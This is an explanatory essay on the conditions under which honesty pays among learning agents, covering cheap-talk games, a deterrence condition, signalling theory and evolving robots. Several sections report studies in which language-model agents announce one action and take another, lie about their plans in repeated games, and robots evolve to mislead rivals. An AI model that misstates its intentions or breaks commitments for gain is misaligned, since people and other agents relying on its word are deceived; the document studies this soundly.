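# What makes honesty pay in populations of learning agents

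## What counts as a lie, and when lying pays

Software agents increasingly deal with one another by bidding in auctions, negotiating, passing on information and making promises. Many learn by reward, so actions that brought more reward in the past become more frequent. These agents have no built-in reason to tell the truth, and they drift towards whichever messages, true or false, are rewarded more. Economists have long asked why a buyer should believe a seller, and biologists have asked the same about animal signals. Computer scientists now ask it about learning programs and language-model agents, in which a large language model reads the messages and picks the actions.

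Richard Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a January 2021 post on the Alignment Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggested that competition among humans may have bred deception and manipulation, and that training many AI agents together could be dangerous for similar reasons. One commenter replied that honesty arose that way too, so multi-agent training might also select for honesty. Another argued that honesty evolved where groups gave their members ways to commit themselves or put liars at a disadvantage, and that without such pressure deception would probably win by default, even among AIs. Both were guessing, but the second reply raises a question that can be studied, namely which conditions put liars at enough of a disadvantage for honesty to win.

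### Senders, receivers and false messages

Suppose a seller agent sells used laptops to buyer agents that shop for their owners. The seller knows the state of each battery, but a buyer finds out only after weeks of use. Before each sale, the seller sends the buyer a description of the laptop. The seller is the *sender*, the agent that knows something and sends a message, and the buyer is the *receiver*, the agent that acts on the message. Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it costs nothing to send and binds nobody.

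The seller can make false claims about a hidden fact ("this battery holds 95% of its original charge"), its own next action ("I will ship by Friday"), or another agent's past conduct ("the other laptop seller shipped late twice last month"). These differ in how the buyer finds out. The buyer will notice a weak battery in time, though it may also be bad luck. A missed shipping date is obvious to a buyer waiting for the parcel. Slander against a rival is the hardest to test, because the buyer wasn't there and, if they believe it, will avoid the one agent whose conduct could refute it.

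*Honesty* here means sending messages that match what the sender knows, intends to do, or saw another agent do. A lie is a message that doesn't match. A false message isn't a lie if the sender believes it, so a seller who reports 95% in good faith because of a faulty testing tool has made a mistake. A seller who promises to ship on Friday and means to, but can't because of a courier strike, has broken a promise without lying.

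*Deception* means causing a false belief in another agent in a way that benefits the deceiver. A lie is therefore not deception if nobody believes it, and a seller who truthfully praises the screen but doesn't mention the battery may still deceive the buyer.

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires beliefs or intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), disregards intentions and counts a signal as deceptive if it led the receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefited the sender. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by contrast, holds that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. On its account, a system believes something to the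 extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. This test is hard to apply to language models, because their apparent beliefs shift easily with context and they readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

The difficulty is manageable for hidden facts, because an experimenter can give the sender a private fact and compare it with the message. It is also manageable in an evolutionary model, where an agent's "intention" is just what its rule will make it do next. Promises by language models are harder to judge. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. Each model was told that it had publicly announced an action, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose in private. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and the researchers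 count every such mismatch as a lie. But the researchers had written the announcements themselves, so that every model would face the same temptations. By the definition used here, the mismatches are at most broken promises, and the models had not chosen to make those promises.

*When Agents Lie*, a companion study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), closes that gap. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. An agent lies about its intentions if its announcement differs from its plan, and breaks a promise if its act differs from its announcement. Where agents broke promises most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaches. But in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody suffers unless somebody makes a sacrifice, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches, and in the other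 cases it seems to have changed its plan after hearing the others.

The one-round study seems to show the opposite. A judge model read the reasoning behind the broken promises and, for most of the models, found little sign that they recognised they were breaking a promise. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. In the one-round games the models gave a brief reason for a single choice, whereas the ten-round prompt had them state both what they planned to do and what they planned to say, which encourages a difference between the two. A written plan is also generated text and may not reflect whatever produced the act. Conclusions about what an agent meant therefore depend a good deal on how one asks, unlike the record of what it said and did.

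### Honest is not the same as cooperative

Lying and selfishness are different, though people tend to conflate them. In the diner's dilemma, one of the games in both studies, five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Each diner ends up with 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. Yet switching from cheap to expensive adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, a gain of 3.8 whatever the others do. Ordering the cheap dish is therefore cooperative and ordering the expensive one is selfish, but whether the diner lied depends on what it announced beforehand.

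In the ten-round experiments, tables that mixed Anthropic's Claude with GPT began with both models announcing cheap and ordering expensive about nine times in ten. Within a few rounds the lying had stopped completely, and both models announced expensive and ordered expensive. Every agent still earned exactly 2. The agents' ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, which makes sense, since their announcements now matched their selfish orders. Tables of five agents running Meta's Llama broke their announcements 98.4% of the time by announcing expensive and then making the generous choice, ordering cheap. They earned 2.99 each, nearly the best the group could get. It is hard to see who benefited from their false messages, so "deception" would be the wrong word for them.

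Being honest about selfish terms still helps the other side somewhat. A buyer who reads "no refunds" can allow for it in the price, which isn't possible when the seller promises full refunds and never gives them.

The distinction also matters for anyone who sets rules. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five agents play a public goods game, in which each agent decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into a pool that grows by 60% and is then divided equally among all five. Each contributed token returns only 0.32 tokens to its giver, so keeping it is the selfish choice. Alibaba's Qwen Plus contributed nothing when it played only with copies of itself, with no manager and no messages. With a manager who could see contributions and issue fines, it contributed in 56 to 76% of its turns, but between 13 and 33% of its messages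 containing a promise did not match what it gave. The researchers conclude that governance changes what agents do but not whether they lie about it. That conclusion is broader than the design supports, because nothing in the rules tied the fines to broken promises. It is safer to conclude that punishing low contributions does not automatically punish lying.

They also describe xAI's Grok 3 as a model that "defects honestly", with 16% cooperation and 0.9% deception. But the 16% comes from groups that could not exchange messages. Once Grok could talk in public, it contributed about 95% of the time, so the dinner tables are the clearer case.

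### Three ways for honesty to win

Suppose that in the laptop market, a truthful seller whom buyers trust earns 3 per round. A seller whom buyers distrust earns 1, because buyers offer a low price however the seller describes the laptop. A trusted seller who lies about a battery earns an extra 3, for a total of 6 in that round.

A *strategy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and a *best reply* is a strategy that earns the most given what the others are doing. In a single sale to a trusting buyer, the seller's best reply is to lie. A buyer who expects this does best to ignore the description, and once buyers ignore descriptions, the seller gains nothing by changing them. The result is an *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium), meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

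An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma. A player who defects earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting is therefore the best reply to either move, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where both players earn 1 when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

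Evolutionary models drop the reasoning. Each agent follows a fixed rule, and rules that earn more leave more copies. *Replicator dynamics* is the usual formula for this: if a strategy has share x of the population and payoff f, and the average payoff is F, then its share grows at the rate x(f − F). Strategies that beat the average spread, and the rest shrink. Start the laptop market with one liar for every nine honest sellers and buyers who believe everything. Liars earn twice what honest sellers earn, so if copies are proportional to earnings the ratio of liars to honest sellers doubles every generation. Liars go from 10% of sellers to 18%, then 31%, 47% and 64%. (Buyers would evolve too, of course, and such trusting ones would not last.)

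A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Where all players have the same role, let E(S,T) be what strategy S earns against strategy T. Then S is stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S,S) > E(T,S), or the two are equal and E(S,T) > E(T,T). The alternative must either earn less against S than S earns against itself, or tie there and earn less against itself than S earns against it.

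In *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL), several agents learn at once by trial and error. Each one tries actions, keeps a running estimate of the reward from each, and shifts towards the better ones. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent can correctly treat the other learners as a fixed part of its environment only while their behaviour stays the same. The agents are in equilibrium when none of them can find a further improvement, and a game can have several equilibria with very different rewards. Suppose two people want to meet, but one prefers the opera and the other football. They are in equilibrium if both go to the opera or both go to the match, and the one who gets their preference receives 2 while the other receives 1. They are also in equilibrium if each picks at random with the right odds, but then they often miss each other and average only two-thirds each.

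So the claim that honesty "wins" can mean at least three different things.

- **Honesty is a best reply.** Given how buyers behave, no seller gains by lying.
- **Honesty resists invaders.** Once honest sellers and watchful buyers are common, rare newcomers of any kind fail to spread. This asks for more than a best reply does. In a market without liars, a buyer who never checks does as well as one who does, and better if checking costs anything. Careless buyers can therefore spread, and liars can follow them in.
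- **Learners reach honesty from ordinary starting points**, such as agents that begin by acting at random. Random messages carry no information, so buyers may learn to ignore them before sellers have learned to make them worth reading, and the market then settles where nobody believes anybody.

A proof about best replies settles nothing about invaders or learners, since stable outcomes and learned outcomes can lie far apart.

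### The deterrence condition

The best-reply question has a compact answer once the seller expects to trade again. It takes five quantities:

- g, the immediate extra payoff from one lie
- q, the *detection probability*: the chance that the lie becomes known to those who will deal with the liar later
- δ, the *continuation probability*: the chance that there is another round after this one
- v, the payoff per round of an agent that others trust
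- u, the payoff per round of an agent that others do not trust

Compare a seller who always tells the truth with one who lies once and is truthful ever after. The truthful seller earns v now, v in the next round if there is one, and so on:

v + δv + δ²v + … = v/(1 − δ)

The one-time liar earns v + g now. With probability q the lie comes out, buyers stop trusting the seller for good, and the future is worth δu/(1 − δ). With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and the future is worth δv/(1 − δ), just as for the truthful seller. The liar's total is

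v + g + qδu/(1 − δ) + (1 − q)δv/(1 − δ)

Subtract one total from the other and nearly everything cancels. The lie fails to pay when

**g ≤ qδ(v − u)/(1 − δ)**

This is the *deterrence condition*: the gain from a lie is no greater than the expected loss of future trust.

In the laptop market v − u = 2. With δ = 0.8, a seller can expect δ/(1 − δ) = 4 further rounds, so a seller who loses the buyers' trust loses 4 × 2 = 8. A lie worth 3 therefore pays only when q, the chance of being caught, is below 3/8 = 0.375. At q = 0.3, truth-telling brings 15 in total, a single lie brings 15.6, and lying in every round until caught brings about 16.4. The threshold is the same for a habitual liar, because each undetected lie leaves the seller in the same position as before.

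The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If δ falls to 0.5, the seller loses only 2 from being distrusted forever, so a lie worth 3 pays even when exposure is certain. The derivation also assumes that buyers never forgive. Softer rules, such as tit-for-tat, which copies a partner's last move, make the loss smaller. If distrust lasted only two rounds, the loss from exposure at δ = 0.8 would be 2.88, which is less than the lie is worth. False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If buyers wrongly condemn a truthful seller one round in ten, honesty protects the seller less, and at q = 0.5 the expected loss from a lie drops from 4 to about 2.3, so a lie worth 3 now pays.

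Shi and colleagues measure g directly in their one-round games. They call it the "deception incentive", the most an agent could gain by departing from its announcement while everyone else keeps to theirs. In the dinner-table example it is 3.8. Because no later round follows in which lost trust could hurt the liar, a lie benefits the agent whenever g is positive, and the prompts told the models to maximise their outcome. Even so, when breaking their word would benefit them but hurt the group, the models did it only 38.4% of the time, against 72.9% when it would benefit them and hurt nobody overall. They also broke their word in 19.3% of the cases where doing so could benefit neither them nor the group. The deterrence condition identifies when a lie benefits an agent, but agents may not act accordingly. A language model brings habits from its training that may fit the game poorly, and even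 an agent that learns inside the game gets the gain from a lie at once, while the loss comes later and only some of the time.

Each feature of an environment that might favour honesty works on one or more of these terms.

| Feature | Effect on the condition | In the laptop market |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | Lower g | The seller earns more when the laptop suits the buyer |
| Signals that cost liars more | Lower g | A warranty is expensive to offer on a bad battery |
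| Repeated encounters | Raise δ | The same buyer comes back |
| Reputation | Raises q and widens v − u | Other buyers hear about the bad battery |
| Observation and audits | Raise q | An inspector tests a sample of batteries |
| Partner choice | Lowers u | Buyers leave a seller they distrust |
| Penalties | Add a sanction s to the loss | An exposed liar forfeits a deposit |
| Binding agreements | Lower g, or remove the option to cheat | A third party holds the payment until the battery passes a test |

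With a penalty s, the condition becomes g ≤ q[s + δ(v − u)/(1 − δ)]. At q = 0.3, a penalty of 2 is just enough to cancel the profit from the lie worth 3.

Because q multiplies the whole right-hand side, neither a long future nor a heavy fine deters anyone from lying if lies are never discovered. The features that act on g can still keep a seller honest in a single sale to a stranger, even if nobody ever tests the battery.

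## Single encounters: shared interests and signals that cost liars more

If the sender and receiver will never meet again and nobody else will hear about the sale, a liar has no future trust to lose. Honesty then pays only if g, the immediate gain from a lie, is zero or less. This can happen because the sender wants the receiver to know the truth, or because a false signal would cost the sender more than the lie brings in.

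### How much truth shared interests allow

When two people's interests coincide completely, the one with information has no reason to mislead the other. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of cheap-talk experiments, includes an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A sexton sees whether the British troops are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs no lantern, one or two in the church belfry. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and decides what warning to give. Both men earn 8 if the warning fits and nothing if it doesn't.

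Besides honest signalling, the game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information. If the sexton hung lanterns at random, Revere would do best to ignore them, and if Revere ignored them, the sexton might as well hang them at random. Sobel notes in his lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2007), that every game of this kind has a babbling equilibrium.

The laptop seller is at the other extreme, since buyers in a single sale do best to ignore its description. Sobel explains that cheap talk can work only if senders who know different things want the receiver to do different things. But laptop sellers all want the buyer to pay a high price, whether their batteries are good or bad.

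Many relationships fall between these extremes. Suppose a shop's agent advises a buyer on how powerful a laptop to get. The agent knows how demanding the buyer's work is, a number t equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses a power level a and wants it to equal t. The shop earns more on stronger machines but has to take back any that are far too strong, so its agent wants a to equal t + b. The *bias* b measures the conflict between them. Each side loses the square of the distance between a and its ideal, which is (a − t)² for the buyer and (a − t − b)² for the agent.

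This is the standard example of the Crawford–Sobel model, introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In equilibrium the buyer never learns t exactly. If the buyer believed every number, the agent would report t plus b. A buyer who expected this would subtract b, and the agent would then have a reason to add more.

Vague statements hold up better. If the agent can only call the work "light", "medium" or "heavy", exaggerating means jumping a whole category, and that overshoots what the agent wants unless t is already close to the border. A buyer who hears that t lies in a certain interval, or *cell*, chooses its midpoint. At a border between two cells the agent has to be indifferent between their midpoints, so its ideal, the border plus b, must lie exactly halfway between them. This works only if each cell is 4b longer than the one below it. With N cells adding up to 1, the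 lowest has length

(1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

which is positive only when **2N(N − 1)b < 1**. The largest N that meets this condition gives the finest equilibrium, the one with the most cells.

When b = 0.05, three cells are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four are not because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2.

| Message | Range of t | Length | Buyer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Light work" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
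| "Medium work" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "Heavy work" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

An agent whose buyer needs 0.10 would like the buyer to choose 0.15. Because 0.15 is closer to 0.07 than to 0.30, the agent truthfully says "light". All three messages are honest but coarse, especially at the top of the scale, where a biased agent has the most to gain from being believed.

The vagueness hurts both sides. The buyer's average squared error is 0.083 under babbling, 0.023 with two cells and 0.016 with three. The agent's average loss is always b² = 0.0025 more than the buyer's, so before it learns t, the agent also prefers as many cells as possible. The agent's temptation to exaggerate leaves it worse off, since its average loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025 if something forced it to state t exactly.

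A smaller bias allows more cells. At b = 0.01 there can be seven, and at 0.25 or above only babbling is left. Sobel and Crawford proved, for a broader class of preferences, that closer interests make the receiver better off if both sides settle on the finest equilibrium. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

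But nothing so far guarantees that they will settle on the three-cell equilibrium, because two cells and babbling are also equilibria when three cells are possible. Sobel's slides describe a way to choose between them. An equilibrium passes if an agent whose buyer has the lightest possible work, t = 0, would not prefer the buyer to know it. With b = 0.05, this agent wants the buyer to choose 0.05, and a fully informed buyer would choose 0. The buyer chooses 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two cells. Both are further from 0.05 than 0 is, so the agent would prefer the buyer to know. With three cells the buyer chooses 0.07, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so only the three-cell equilibrium passes.

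The test matters because small amounts of honesty are enough to enforce it. In one of Sobel's two cases, every sender loses a little by lying. In the other, a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers always believe what they hear. Either rules out babbling here, however small the loss or however few such players there are. The result assumes that senders with higher t never send lower messages. It also concerns only equilibria, so it doesn't show that a population would move away from babbling.

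### Language models tell more than the theory allows

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used the Crawford–Sobel model as a benchmark for language models. Eight models played the sender, from older ones such as GPT-4o to reasoning models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which work through a problem before they answer. Each model saw t, the bias and the payoff rule, and sent one short message. The study tested five levels of bias, with 200 values of t for each combination of model, bias and prompt. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its payoff, and some stressed honesty. Including follow-up tests, the study made 39,569 model calls.

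They scored the messages from 0, for babbling, to 1, for full revelation. The averages below leave out Meta's Llama, which broke the message format 16% of the time.

| Bias b | Cells in the finest equilibrium | Score at that equilibrium | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows, and only slightly less as the conflict grew. Telling a model to maximise its payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

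The models mostly stated t + b, so it would be a mistake to read this as honesty. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Because the messages were usually bare numbers, it isn't obvious what they asserted. The number is false as a report of t, but as a suggestion of what the receiver should choose, it is a frank statement of what the sender wants.

The effect of exaggerating depends on the receiver. A receiver who takes the number as t will choose t + b, exactly what the sender wants. The benchmark's receiver was a statistical program that had learned from the sender's messages what each number meant, so it subtracted b, chose t and left the sender with a loss of b². The equilibrium's vague messages would have left the sender with a larger loss, because this receiver does not discount messages more heavily when they become more precise. The researchers make the same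 point and conclude that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

The researchers also tested whether the models could be vague if prompted. When told how many cells the equilibrium has, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct cell in 84 to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. The four models without a reasoning mode almost never did. Some of this may be pattern-matching, because GPT-5.5 mostly accepted a number of cells that no equilibrium can have. Gemini, given the same false number, still stated the correct cells in 9 to 35% of its messages.

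People show a similar pattern. In the experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, human senders reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, but often still more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

### Robots that shared food and robots that hid it

Senders in the Crawford–Sobel model calculate what each message will bring them, but shared interests matter just as much to agents that calculate nothing. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots that searched for food in a square arena three metres across. A food source and a poison source gave off the same red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. It could also switch on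 a blue light, visible to the other robots, without penalty. Thirty numbers in each robot's genome, random at first, determined how it moved and when it switched on its light.

The robots had a reason not to reveal food, because only eight of the ten in a colony could fit around it, and they sometimes pushed one another away. They could not recognise individuals, so they could not reward an honest neighbour or avoid a dishonest one.

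The researchers formed colonies of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and bred the next generation from either the best fifth of all robots or every robot in the best fifth of the colonies. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations. They also ran the same experiment with the blue lights disabled.

In three of the four combinations, working lights improved the colonies' scores. Where clones lived together and whole colonies competed, the robots in 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near food and approach blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. The populations that signalled food averaged about 260 points, against 197 for those that signalled poison. Yet no population switched systems in the last 200 generations, because a robot that changed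 only how it signalled, or only how it responded, would have disrupted a system that worked. Evolution can therefore keep a population in the worse system even when no robot has a reason to lie.

The exception was the combination of unrelated robots and individual selection. In all 20 populations, robots tended to light up away from the food, and the colonies did worse than those without lights. In 17 of the 20, the robots still approached blue light. The researchers' likely explanation starts with the early generations, when robots lit up at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, and following it helped them find food. Once robots followed blue light, a robot could deceive the others by lighting up somewhere else, which reduced the crowd at the food. Over the last 200 generations, the attraction to blue light weakened.

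Relatedness and colony selection both push g below zero in the deterrence condition. A robot that misleads its clones harms copies of its own genome, and one that misleads its colony makes the whole colony, itself included, less likely to reproduce. Either one was enough to produce useful signals, so unrelated agents can evolve them if they succeed or fail together. But even with the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection scored lowest of all, probably because the poor foragers in a good colony reproduced along with the good ones.

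Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at the competitive case, with unrelated robots and individual selection. They measured how much information the light revealed by how well the direction of the most blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they forced robots to light up at random half the time, this information kept increasing as the robots became better at finding food. When the use of the light could evolve, the information peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until generation 46, as robots evolved to keep their lights off at the food.

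The robots never hid the food's location completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time, and on average robots were still slightly attracted to blue light. This happens because as the light becomes a less reliable guide to food, other robots follow it less, so a robot loses less by leaving it on. Selection against the remaining signallers becomes so weak that new mutations replace them about as fast as they disappear.

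A robot that keeps its light off at the food withholds information but doesn't lie. The same competition can select both for keeping quiet and for misleading others, so a rule against false messages would address only part of the problem.

### The begging game

When interests diverge too far for cheap talk to work, a costly signal still may. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the *handicap principle*, which holds that animal signals are honest because they are wasteful. On this view, a peacock's train is a reliable sign of quality because only a strong male can survive while carrying it.

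The usual illustration is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith named after a soldier said to have given his water to another wounded man. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) uses a version with a parent who has some food and a child who is either needy or healthy. Only the child knows which it is. The child can beg, at a cost c, or stay silent, and the parent then gives the food or keeps it. Going without food lowers a needy child's fitness by n and a healthy child's by h, where n is larger. Giving the food away lowers the parent's fitness by d. The table shows each player's fitness, before the cost of begging, for n = 0.9, h = 0.4 and d = 0.3.

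| | Parent gives | Parent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Needy child | 1 | 1 − n = 0.1 |
| Healthy child | 1 | 1 − h = 0.6 |
| Parent | 1 − d = 0.7 | 1 |

Because parent and child are relatives, each values the other's fitness at a fraction k of its own, say k = 0.5. Feeding a needy child is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the parent, more than the 0.3 the parent loses by giving up the food. Feeding a healthy child is worth just 0.2, so the parent wants to feed only needy children.

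A child also counts half of the parent's loss, 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the food is worth 0.75 to a needy child and 0.25 to a healthy one. If begging carried no penalty, every child would beg. If it lowers a child's payoff by between 0.25 and 0.75, only needy children gain by begging, and the parent can trust them. In general, honest begging is an equilibrium when n ≥ c + kd ≥ h, provided the parent wants to feed only the needy.

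That seems to support Zahavi, since the needy child has to pay at least 0.25 for the parent to believe it. But the equilibrium may be hard to reach. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which honest begging was an equilibrium, and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. They then let parents and children evolve by replicator dynamics. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting mixture led to honest begging. The populations usually had a better chance when begging cost little more than the minimum. (Reinforcement learners may end up somewhere else again: *Maynard Smith revisited* found that, for some payoffs, they learn to hand over the resource without any signal.)

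### What matters is the cost of the lie

In the begging game, every child loses the same amount by begging, which hides the difference between what an honest child loses and what a liar would lose. Suppose instead that a healthy child loses 0.3 by begging and a needy child loses nothing. A healthy child still has no reason to beg, because the food is worth only 0.25 to it. The needy child's signal is therefore as believable as before, and it would stay believable even if needy children benefited from the begging itself. Healthy children are deterred by what they would lose if they begged, so no child suffers that loss as long as all of them are honest.

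Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved this for a broad class of games in which the signaller's quality and the receiver's response vary continuously. They wrote the effect of signalling on the signaller's fitness as a sum of terms around the honest equilibrium. One term is the cost to an honest signaller. Others describe the effects of asking for a little more or less than the honest amount. Honesty requires that the signaller gain nothing by deviating in this way, which restricts only the terms for deviating. The honest signaller's cost can be positive, zero or negative. This also holds when costs and benefits multiply instead of adding up, although the terms then depend on one another.

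Számadó and colleagues argue that many biologists thought honesty had to be costly because of how they read an influential model that Alan Grafen published in 1990. The model assumed that stronger signals always cost more, and that the lowest-quality signallers send no signal and incur no cost. Under those assumptions, every other signaller must incur a cost, but honesty itself doesn't require one. Evidence from animals also fits poorly with Zahavi's view that honest signals must be costly. Peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones, and the begging calls of young birds cost much less than researchers had often assumed.

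The proof refutes the claim that honest signals *must* be costly to their senders, though a particular signal may well be. The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't show that any population would reach an honest equilibrium.

A warranty works the same way in the laptop market. Offering one costs a seller with a good battery little, because it expects few claims. In the earlier example, a seller with a bad battery would gain 3 by lying, so the warranty keeps it honest if the expected claims come to at least 3. This works in a single sale between strangers, as long as something makes the seller honour the warranty.

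Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. In each of 20 rounds, the computer made each player a high-quality sender, a low-quality sender or a receiver. It then reshuffled the players so that nobody could build a relationship. The sender chose between two meaningless symbols, and the receiver decided whether to give the sender a resource. Senders of either quality won 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers won 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

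The researchers varied the extra price of one of the symbols, the "strong" signal. It was either zero, 1,500 forints for every sender, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. In the last case, a low-quality sender would lose money by sending the strong signal even if the receiver believed it. Separately, the researchers varied whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints in total for the strong signal, paid nothing, or received 100.

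| Extra price of the strong signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| The same for all senders | 56% | 52% |
| Higher for low-quality senders | 71% | 58% |

The total amount high-quality senders paid made no significant difference to honesty, which was 60% when they paid to signal, 57% when the signal was free and 59% when they received money for it.

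This favours the trade-off account, but the comparison was uneven. The total payment varied by only 200 forints, against a prize of 1,200, while the extra price for a liar ranged from nothing to more than the whole prize. A handicap much larger than 100 forints might have had an effect. Even with the right prices, signalling was far from fully honest. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders avoided the strong signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used it. Receivers didn't fully rely on the signals either, and over the whole game they gave the resource to more than a third of those who sent the weak one.

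### Cheap signals that are partly honest

Suppose begging costs every child only 0.1, well below the 0.25 needed to keep healthy children quiet, and that 30% of children are needy. If parents fed every child that begged, all the healthy children would beg. Parents would then do best to feed nobody, since the average child isn't needy enough. Once parents fed nobody, begging would be wasted effort, so children would stop.

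In a *hybrid equilibrium* between these outcomes, all needy children and some healthy ones beg, and parents feed some of the children that beg and none that stay silent. With the numbers used here, 64% of healthy children beg and parents feed 40% of beggars. Healthy children are then indifferent between begging and staying silent, because a 40% chance of food worth 0.25 to them equals the 0.1 cost of begging. Of the children that beg, 40% are needy, which is the share at which parents are indifferent between feeding a beggar and not. Begging therefore raises a parent's estimate of the probability that a child is needy from 30% to 40%. Silence is more informative, because only healthy children are silent.

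If the cost of begging rises from 0.1 to 0.2, parents feed 80% of beggars instead of 40%, but 64% of healthy children still beg. That proportion leaves parents indifferent between feeding a beggar and refusing, and it stays the same because the parents' payoffs haven't changed. Raising the cost therefore makes parents more responsive without making children more honest, until it reaches 0.25 and honest begging becomes an equilibrium.

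Kane and Zollman's simulations suggest that such partial honesty evolves more easily than full honesty. They gave the child a choice of two signals, one costly enough to support full honesty and the other with a cost low enough for a hybrid equilibrium. In the vast majority of 1,000 random games, more starting mixtures led to the hybrid than to full honesty. Some evidence from people comes from a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues, described by Számadó, Samu and Takács, in which partly informative signalling developed between players with conflicting interests.

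The hybrid equilibrium works poorly when signals cost almost nothing. At a cost of 0.01, parents in the example would feed only 4% of beggars, which is hard to distinguish from ignoring them all. Simulated populations also had trouble reaching a hybrid equilibrium when the cost was close to zero.

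## Repeated encounters with the same partner

Two agents that expect to meet again have more to lose from breaking a promise than strangers do, because each can base how it treats the other on how the other behaved in earlier encounters, which is called *direct reciprocity*.

Suppose the agents of two laptop shops agree to swap surplus stock. Every Monday, each agent promises to send the models the other shop is short of, then loads its van without seeing what the other has loaded. If both keep their promises, each shop earns 2. If only one sends stock, it earns 0 and the other earns 3. If neither sends anything, each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 3), the reward (R = 2), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0).

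In a single swap, both shops do best to send nothing. Now let them swap every week, with a probability δ after each swap that there will be another, and let each follow a rule of permanent retaliation: send the stock until the other shop fails to, then never send anything again. A shop that always keeps its promise earns R every week, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A shop that breaks it earns T once and P ever after, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

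**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With these payoffs the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, an honest shop can expect 5 in total and a cheating shop 4.5. At δ = 0.4, the honest shop can expect 3.3 and the cheating shop 3.7. The formula is the deterrence condition with q = 1, because a missing delivery can't be overlooked. The gain g is T − R, and the shop risks falling from v = R to u = P.

The threat is also credible. Once retaliation has started, if only one shop resumes sending stock, it gets nothing back and earns 0 instead of 1.

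### Trust becomes possible, and so do many other outcomes

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. It covers any average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of moves, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. For any such payoffs, some equilibrium produces them if δ is close enough to 1.

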